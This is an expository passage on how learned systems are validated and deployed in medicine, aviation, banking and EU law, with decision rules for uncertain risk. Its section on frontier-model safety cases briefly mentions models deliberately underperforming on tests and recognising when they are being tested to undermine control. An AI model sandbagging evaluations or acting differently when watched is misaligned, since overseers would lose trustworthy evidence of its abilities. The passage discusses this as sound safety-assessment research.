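MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, before the trial's interval cancer result appeared in January 2026. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations that radiologists had read without AI (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026).

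| Examinations given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the radiologists had found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| The radiologists' false positives | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version agreed more often with the radiologists, both when they were right and when they had raised a false alarm. It was no better at flagging the interval cancers, where they most needed help. The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, although 23 of the 200 moved up to it and 24 dropped out of it. MASAI's results probably carry over to the new version in broad terms, but old images can't show how radiologists would have reacted to the new scores.

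Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a way to avoid starting again with each version. Their design, BRIDGE, suits models that pick out high-risk patients for some extra step, such as an MRI scan. In the first trial, the researchers decide at random which high-risk patients get the scan. When a new model arrives, they run it on the old trial's patients. If both models flag a patient, her result still counts, because she would have been in the new trial too. The researchers then recruit only patients whom the new model flags and the old one doesn't. When the two trials are the same size and each model flags the same share of patients, the number of new recruits is

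new recruits = full trial size × (1 − share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flagged)

Nercessian and colleagues simulated this for two models that predict breast cancer from mammograms. A full trial of the newer model would need 20,392 high-risk women. The older model had flagged 46.6% of the same examinations, so 9,503 records could be reused. That would save 1,901 MRI scans at $1,500 each, or about $2.85 million. With a third model, built to rate breast density, the overlap was only 2.5%, so almost no records could be reused.

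Reuse reduces the number of recruits and scans, but not the number of women whose mammograms the new model has to score. The model flags 5% of women, so finding 20,392 flagged women takes about 408,000 mammograms. With reuse, the researchers need to recruit only 10,889 women, but these women make up 2.7% of everyone screened, so finding them still takes about 408,000 mammograms. The recruits would also need three years of follow-up, during which another version of the model could appear.

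Reuse is valid only if patients, treatments and outcomes have stayed the same, and if doctors follow both models' advice equally. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of a preventive drug that becomes common among high-risk women between the trials and lowers their cancer rate. The Nashville result makes doctors' compliance an equally serious worry. The method would also be hard to apply to MASAI, because the system influenced both how radiologists read an image and which images got a second reading.

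### Other clinics and other readers

The 29% gain comes from one region, one brand of mammography machine and radiologists who mostly read over 5,000 examinations a year. Hernström and colleagues compare it with results from non-randomised studies elsewhere. In Spain, detection rose by 42%, from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, but radiologists called back over 6% of women, compared with about 2% in MASAI. Two studies in Sweden and Hungary, which used AI differently, found gains of 4–5%.

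The effect seems to have changed even within MASAI. Detection was about 20% higher with AI among the first 80,033 women. The overall figure was 29%, so the radiologists must have found roughly 90 cancers with AI and 60 without it among the remaining 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the system. Luck could also explain much of the change, but if the radiologists were learning, a clinic that installs the software shouldn't expect the full benefit at once.

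### Skills without the system

People who get used to a system's help may become worse at working without it. Budzyn and colleagues (2025) examined this in colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After clinics began routinely using software that marks possible growths on the screen, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Sánchez reports. The study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could also have caused the drop.

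In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
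|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues note that Budzyn's doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Pedersen's study wasn't randomised either, and it can't rule out a fall to about 23% for experienced doctors. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence for and against it is still weak.

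Most trials would miss such a loss, because they don't test the staff without the system afterwards. In MASAI, it could even have exaggerated the AI's advantage, because the same radiologists read for both groups. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group. There is no clear sign that this happened, since detection in that group was 5.1 per 1,000 in the interim analysis and 5.0 overall.

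### When trials and field records disagree

In breast screening, randomised and non-randomised studies have both found higher detection with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. One of them also found 32% fewer false positives, whereas the randomised MASAI trial found no reduction. MASAI is better evidence of how AI affects false positives, because the groups in the other study may have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

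The evidence for colonoscopy software is mixed. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Yet Pedersen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies that found no benefit in everyday practice, and the experienced doctors in their own study didn't improve either. They also cite a randomised trial in everyday clinics that found no effect, so the lack of benefit can't be put down to poor controls alone. The early trials probably show what the software can do when doctors pay attention to it. The trial in everyday clinics is a better guide to what a clinic will gain.

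Field records are better than trials for studying rare harms, new versions and patients unlike those enrolled in trials. They can also expose a faulty claim about accuracy, as they did with Epic's first sepsis model, but they couldn't establish whether that model's alerts saved lives. A trial is worth the expense to answer that question, even if it tests a version that hospitals will soon replace.

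Some questions need both a randomised trial and long-term records, such as whether the 65 additional cancers diagnosed in the MASAI trial's AI group were overdiagnosed. The MASAI team found its cancers partly through the regional cancer registry, which could go on recording diagnoses in both groups for years. If AI mostly found dangerous tumours early, the control group should eventually catch up, and more of its cancers should be advanced when doctors find them. If the gap never closes, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation. But the comparison works only while the control group goes without AI. Once the clinics use AI for everyone, it may overdiagnose women in the control group too, which would close the gap without showing that AI had found dangerous tumours early.

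## How validation enters decisions to deploy

Most organisations have to decide without a randomised trial whether to use a learned system. Regulators and companies in each field have worked out how much evidence is enough, who must produce it and what to do about the things it cannot establish. Their answers depend as much on the field's history as on the technology. The same image network might need a comparison with an older product in a hospital, engineering documents in an aircraft and a report from an independent colleague in a bank.

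### Clearance by resemblance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many that consist only of software. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale (the predicate). A program that flags bleeding on brain scans might qualify by performing as well as an older program on a set of stored scans. The manufacturer runs the comparison and FDA staff review it, but nobody has to show that patients do better. A new kind of device with no predicate can take a stricter route, De Novo, where the manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

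Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues warn in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that 510(k) lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next, because many predicates were never rigorously tested. Small losses in sensitivity can also add up. If reviewers accept five devices in a row, each two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth is ten points less sensitive than the original.

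According to one paper, 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 were linked to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another stand-in for health. Only three had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

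Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would often miss a trial that researchers ran after clearance. Their count is better evidence of what companies show the FDA than of what researchers know. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. For software that measures the width of an artery, checking that the measurements are accurate may be enough. The lack of a trial matters more for software that predicts illness, since the Nashville trial showed that accurate warnings can leave patients no better off.

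### Recalls of authorised devices

If skipping clinical validation does harm, devices without it should have more problems later. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
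| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold difference shrinks when the calculation accounts for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports against it, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2–12.7% and 1.6–16.8%, largely overlap. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, and a recall for a hardware fault, such as a bad cable, is weak evidence about how well a network was validated.

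But the adjusted figures may understate the value of validation, because Ren and colleagues also adjust for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. Poor validation could cause those problems, which could then lead to a recall, so adjusting for them would remove part of validation's effect. The study includes only 43 recalled devices, too few to settle the question.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), had similar findings. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, it found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, with fewer recalls among validated devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A trial period in a few hospitals might have caught faults that showed up so quickly.

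A buyer may not learn much even from a reported study. Of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only four had details of the study's design, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The most common problem that Ren and colleagues found among recalled devices concerned how people used them, which no test on stored images could have revealed.

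### Approving the next version in advance

Retraining a network changes the device, and under the older rules a significant change required another application. The FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and validate each one, and what effect it could have. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release the changes it covers without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

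Suppose a company plans to retrain a mammography network every year on images from new scanners. The company could commit to releasing a new version only if, on a locked set of images, it finds at least as many cancers as the version it replaces and raises no more false alarms. If the FDA approved this plan, it would be approving the test for future versions before they exist.

This arrangement is reasonable, because otherwise known faults would stay in place while an application waits. But the plan's value depends on the quality of its test. The Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions was a test of this kind, and it couldn't show how radiologists would react to the new scores. A locked test set also becomes a less independent check if the company tunes each version until it passes.

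### Software a doctor can check

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that law. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and doesn't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, which is partly why radiology dominates the list of authorised devices.

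The 2HELPS2B seizure score shows what the condition is meant to achieve, because a doctor can add up the six items and disagree with any of them. For a learned system, the FDA wants a plain-language account in the software or its labelling. CITI Program, a training provider, says this should include the intended patients, the data used for development, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations. The account can describe the general approach as machine learning. A developer might therefore provide much of this information for a network that nobody can follow from input to output. A doctor who reads it would learn how well the system performs on average, but not why it gave a particular answer for a particular patient.

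Software for time-critical decisions may fail the test for exemption, because the FDA holds that a professional who has to act at once has no time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

This boundary matters because developers of exempt software don't have to show the FDA any evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite Epic's first sepsis model as an example of what goes wrong with weakly tested devices. But Epic released that model without FDA clearance, so stricter rules for cleared devices would not have stopped it.

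### Certifying how engineers built the software

Nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours before an aircraft enters service, so aviation regulators examine how the developers worked. Under the main software standard, DO-178C (2011), engineers first decide what would happen if the software failed. If people would probably die, the software is Level A and the developers have to meet 71 objectives. Someone other than the person who did the work has to check 30 of these. Software whose failure would be a minor nuisance has 26 objectives.

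Under many of the objectives, developers have to trace each written requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and explain any code that serves no requirement. At Level A, they also have to show that their tests exercised every decision in the program, including each condition that could change a decision by itself.

A neural network can satisfy the testing objective without anyone learning much about the network. Its program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative numbers to zero, so a handful of inputs will run every line, whatever the weights are. Tracing, by contrast, can't be done, because no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

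The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), it asks developers to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and justify the claim that performance on test data will carry over to operation. The guidance covers systems that assist or work alongside a person, and EASA left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, it opened consultation on its first formal proposal for AI rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is similarly gradual. It distinguishes networks whose weights stay fixed after certification from those that go on learning in flight, and calls for experience from low-risk uses to come first.

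Learning assurance suits a component such as ACAS Xu, which has five numerical inputs with known ranges. It is much harder to apply to a system that detects runways in camera images. To show that the data cover every relevant condition, the developer must first list those conditions, and may miss combinations such as fog or glare with a dirty lens. Engineers can add a conventional safety monitor, like the one Zhao and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars, but this works only if a simple program can detect the network's errors.

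### Independent validators in banks

Banks have the longest experience of formally validating statistical models. From 2011, large US banks followed guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. These reviewers examine the model's design and data, monitor it in use, and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes.

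Under the guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints until someone fixes them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Where validation isn't feasible, for example because data are scarce, the bank should tell the model's users so and add other controls.

Lenders can validate models more easily than hospitals can, because they find out whether each loan is repaid. But they learn this only about people they lent to. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a whole group of good borrowers, the bank will have no repayment data from that group to reveal the mistake. The model's users may not question it either. The OCC noted in 2011 that users are less likely to challenge results that favour them.

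In April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance with a looser version, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model | Challengers need "sufficient independence", but rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
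| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, with compensating controls | Also for an urgent business need, with attention to limits and monitoring |

The 2026 guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies also accept that, for some models, using interpretability measures or comparisons with other models is more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. This accommodates opaque models, but it also means that some validations will rely on post-hoc explanations, which have proved unreliable in experiments with planted faults.

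The new guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents that take actions by themselves. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies give the reason that both are novel and changing rapidly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out the problems alone. A law-firm memorandum on Mondaq explains that the usual methods fit these systems badly because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and often no single answer is correct. Testers can deal with the variation by asking each question many times and counting the bad replies, but the lack of a single correct answer is a harder problem, because they must first agree on which replies are bad.

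The OCC filled part of the gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that creates no new requirements for banks. (Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence.) Examiners are to look mainly at what a system could do if it went wrong, and less at how sophisticated it is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC's example that a simple agent able to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework puts real-time credit decisions in the highest of its four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the next.

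According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that one validation may not be enough when a supplier can later change the model or its instructions. Sorting agents by the possible consequences of their actions makes sense when they are poorly understood, because people can usually say what an agent is allowed to do even if they can't predict what it will do.

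### Residual risk under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies one procedure to the uses it lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and parts of policing and justice, and to learned components in products such as medical devices. A provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give users the information and training they need. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable.

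The Act does not set a numerical limit for what is "acceptable", but it requires tests against measures and thresholds that the provider has fixed beforehand, like the 2HELPS2B team's pass mark. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, without outside approval. Two companies could therefore measure the same error rate in the same kind of product and reach opposite conclusions while both follow the rules.

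These duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards providers would use to show compliance weren't ready. Other EU law, including the rules on medical devices and personal data, applies in the meantime.

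### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The makers of the most capable language models largely decide for themselves what evidence a release requires. Before release, they test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Several have published thresholds for these abilities, along with the safeguards they intend to have in place when a model crosses one.

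A capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it turned on stricter protections because it could no longer rule this out. With the same test results, a company that waits for proof of danger would have released the model with weaker protections.

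Some researchers want developers to set out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and railway engineers already write them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe several arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. That conclusion needs at least four premises:

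- The tests cover the abilities that the harm would require.
- The model fails those tests.
- The testers tried hard enough to bring out what it can do.
- The model was not underperforming on purpose.

If an argument depends on four premises and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, assuming the doubts are independent. Writing the premises down helps critics see which claims to challenge, though it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

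The last premise has become the hardest to defend. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, say that models' ability to undermine control, including by recognising when they are being tested, is a major practical challenge for safety testing. They add that some models now outscore experts with doctorates on certain tests related to biological and chemical weapons, so developers may no longer be able to claim that their models lack those abilities. Developers then have to argue that their safeguards will hold, but Bengio and colleagues report that people can consistently get around existing ones. Developers also increasingly use AI for oversight, and that AI needs to be validated too.

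Developers can also choose to delay. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

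Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect may be this small partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. The estimate covers only timing, not what six weeks of security work might achieve or the effect of the release pause, which keeps unvalidated models away from the public while it lasts.

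### Limits, stages and withdrawal

When validation is incomplete, organisations in all these fields tend to use the same few measures. The easiest is to narrow the use. A hospital can restrict a network to the kinds of scanners and patients in its validation study, and a bank can cap the loans that a new model may approve. These restrictions remove distribution shift, provided that staff follow them. A network tested only on adults has nothing built in to stop staff from using it on a child.

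Staged release lets evidence build up while few people are exposed. To assess how chatbots affect mental health, Bengio and colleagues recommend real-world trials and a gradual rollout, as for a new drug. By the 3/*p* rule, if 10,000 people use a system and none suffers serious harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million users, that could still mean up to 30,000 people seriously harmed. The limit may also be wrong if later users differ from early ones, or if harms go unnoticed or unreported.

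A developer that publishes a model's weights can't later recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to test such models for the worst case before release, including deliberate retraining for harmful purposes.

Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US regulators were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems and whether people remained involved in key decisions. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions procedures for suspending a system and reversing its actions, along with records detailed enough to reconstruct what it did. Without an agreed trigger for withdrawing a model, many hospitals were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after the Michigan study exposed its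 weakness.

Outright refusals are hard to study. The FDA publishes the devices it authorises but not the applications it turns down, and banks have no reason to announce the models they reject. Surveys of authorised devices therefore can't show how many poor ones the process kept out.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Regulators' main safeguard is a person who checks the output. The FDA's exemption assumes that doctors will review the basis of a recommendation, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the OCC's examiners ask whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

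Dratsch and colleagues tested such a safeguard in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
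|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and they rejected 18% of the correct suggestions. If a system were wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000, very experienced reviewers would, at these rates, fix about nine of the 20 errors and replace about 170 of the 980 correct answers with wrong ones. Many of those changes would do no harm, because neighbouring categories differ only slightly. But when a system is rarely wrong, a reviewer can easily add more errors than they remove. Nearly a third of the suggestions in this test were wrong, which should have made the radiologists more alert than they would be with a system that errs once in a thousand cases.

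Explaining a model's advice to reviewers may not protect them from its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, accuracy fell to about 62%. When the advice came with a picture marking the regions behind the model's answer, accuracy was 64%, and the difference between the two kinds of advice could easily be due to chance. This is a serious problem for any rule that assumes reviewers are protected from a bad recommendation if they can see its basis.

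Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. Human review is therefore most promising while a system is still weaker than its reviewers, or when a reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as what the patient said that morning.

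How an organisation arranges the review also matters. Asking reviewers for their own judgement first can help, as it seemed to in the apartment-price experiments. The 2011 guidance also told banks to record every case in which staff overrule a model and to check whether the staff turned out to be right. If they usually are, the model needs revision. If nobody ever overrules it, the bank can't tell from the records whether the model is excellent or the reviewers have stopped checking. Airport security services have the same doubt about their baggage screeners, so they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays and count how many the screeners find.

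## Weighing harms against benefits when probabilities are poorly known

After testing a system, narrowing its use and appointing people to check it, an organisation still has to decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The usual method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. With a learned system, the most important probability is often unknown.

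### Twenty lives a year against 500 at once

Imagine a network that sets drug doses in all of a country's hospitals. It saves 20 lives a year by avoiding ordinary dosing mistakes. But each year there is also an unknown chance, *q*, of a systematic failure. A new drug or a change in laboratory equipment leads the network to give wrong doses everywhere, and 500 patients die before staff realise. The average number of lives saved per year is

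20 − 500*q*

The system breaks even when *q* is 4%. If the hospitals care only about the total number of deaths, they should use it when *q* is lower and refuse it when *q* is higher.

Opacity makes high values of *q* harder to rule out, though it doesn't necessarily raise *q*. If the system were a short formula, pharmacists could work out its largest possible doses and might agree that *q* lies between 0.1% and 1%. They could then approve it without knowing where in that range *q* falls. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this breakeven analysis. His example is a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting even at the low end. With a network that nobody can follow, pharmacists might be unable to rule out any value from zero to 20%. The system could then, on average, do anything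 from saving 20 lives a year to losing 80, and breakeven analysis couldn't settle whether to approve it.

Testing narrows the range. Suppose the hospitals can first run the network without giving its doses to patients. The table shows what they could conclude from a clean record, under the optimistic assumptions that the years are independent and the network never changes.

| Years without a failure | Average *q* | Lives saved per year at that average | 95% upper bound on *q* | Lives saved per year at that bound |
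|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −230 | 100% | −480 |
| 10 | 8.3% | −22 | 26% | −109 |
| 24 | 3.8% | 1 | 12% | −39 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 10 | 5.8% | −9 |
| 74 | 1.3% | 13 | 4.0% | just above 0 |

The average comes from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *q* from zero to 100% as equally likely before testing. After *n* clean years, the average is 1/(*n* + 2). The upper bound comes from the same reasoning as the 3/*p* rule.

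### Using the average or the upper bound

A hospital that decides by expected value would start using the network after 24 clean years, when the average first drops below 4%. The argument for this rule is that it counts every death equally, whether a failure or a delay causes it. If the network is sound, waiting 24 years causes 480 deaths, almost as many as one failure would.

The rule's weakness is its prior, which rests on the principle of insufficient reason, the idea that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat them all as equally likely. Sunstein considers this essentially arbitrary, since ignorance gives no more support to equal probabilities than to any others. The choice of prior affects how soon the rule permits use. The Jeffreys prior, another standard prior for expressing ignorance, puts more weight on values near zero and 100%. It gives an average of 0.5/(*n*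 + 1) and permits use after only 12 years.

Records of similar systems provide a better starting point. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) estimates crash rates for insurers from 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. Each area's estimate is a weighted average of its own record and the combined record of all four, with its own record getting between 12% and 46% of the weight. Even the estimate for the area with the most informative record therefore depends mainly on the combined record. This works because crashes are fairly common. The dosing network's systematic failure has never happened, and there may be no similar networks with long enough records to estimate how often it would happen.

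A more cautious hospital would wait until the 95% upper bound drops below 4%, which takes 74 years. This rule needs no prior, so a developer can't shorten the wait by offering an optimistic one. It also guards against the risk that *q* is above 4% even when its average is below 4%. With the uniform prior, that risk is still 36% after 24 clean years.

If the network is sound, waiting the extra 50 years would result in another 1,000 deaths. The 95% confidence level is only a convention, and the wait would be 40 years at 80% confidence or 113 years at 99%. Whoever picks the level is judging how much worse it is to approve a bad system than to refuse a good one, and should state that judgment.

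### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In its worst year, the dosing network causes a net loss of 480 lives, while not using it leaves the number of deaths unchanged. Maximin therefore rejects the network, and no record of use without failures can change that, because a failure remains possible.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

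The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted version in 2006, building on conditions that John Rawls had set out for a theory of justice. Gardiner would use maximin only when four things are true:

- People have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
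- Those outcomes are realistic.

In an example Sunstein takes from Gardiner, a person must choose between two options. With the first, they either win $100 or get shot, and with the second, they either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to choose the second.

The dosing network arguably meets every condition except the one about gains, because 20 lives a year matter a great deal. If it only saved the hospitals some paperwork, it would meet all four and Gardiner's rule would forbid it, which seems right. But Sunstein objects that the rule then risks being trivial, since few people would dispute giving up a small gain to avoid a possible catastrophe. The disputed cases are those where refusal means giving up a large gain. *There is no core to precaution* makes a different objection, that no single rule can capture the many things people do to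 be careful.

Sunstein doesn't accept economists' standard complaint that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because he says the complaint assumes that people have probabilities to work with, which is the point in dispute. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. People can often give rough answers to both questions without knowing any probabilities.

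Hospitals can also apply maximin to the values of *q* that testing hasn't excluded, instead of to the worst imaginable year. They then assume *q* is at its upper bound and check whether the network still saves lives on average, which is the same as the 74-year rule.

Another rule, minimax regret, compares the most people could lose by wrongly refusing the network with the most they could lose by wrongly using it, and picks the option with the smaller loss. If *q* is zero, refusing the network loses 20 lives a year. If *q* is at its upper bound *u*, using it loses 500*u* − 20 lives a year on average. The two losses are equal when *u* falls to 8%, so this rule permits use after 36 clean years. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a form of precaution because it gives weight to lost benefits, while Hansson prefers maximin because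 he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome.

### Precautionary principles

Governments usually express caution in words. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The same reasoning would support fitting the dosing network with a simple device that blocks extreme doses, even if nobody can prove that the network would ever order one. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists wrote in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

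In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option. It forbids using the network, which might kill 500 people, but it also forbids refusing it, because 20 more people would then die each year. He thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, and they tend to trust nature more than new technology.

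His criticism is convincing against a rule that forbids creating any risk. It is much weaker against the Rio wording, which requires precautions to be cost-effective, and against Gardiner's conditions. A burden of proof isn't paralysing either, since a regulator who applies it knows what to do while proof is missing. Its fault is that it leaves out the deaths that occur in the meantime.

Rules that put avoiding catastrophe above everything else can also conflict with other accepted principles of choice. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson showed this for a kind of rule that allows only the system less likely to cause a catastrophe, or either system when the chances are equal. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) proves that the conflict remains even when people can't compare every probability or every outcome.

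Suppose two dosing networks have the same small chance of causing a disaster. In years without one, the first network usually saves 20 lives and occasionally 10, while the second usually saves 10 and occasionally 20. The rule allows either, although the first is plainly better. Defenders of the rule could use ordinary benefits to break ties, but they would still have to reject a network that saves 1,000 lives a year in favour of one that saves a single life if the first were even slightly more likely to cause a disaster.

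In a 2024 essay, Sunstein considers a narrower Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks. A modest version would give catastrophes some extra weight without ignoring everything else. If regulators counted 500 deaths in one failure as equal to 1,000 separate deaths, the break-even probability would fall to 2%, and under the uniform prior they could permit use after 49 years. They would have to justify the doubling. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in medicine, which supports the extra weight, but the families of the 20 people who die each year without the network could fairly object to it.

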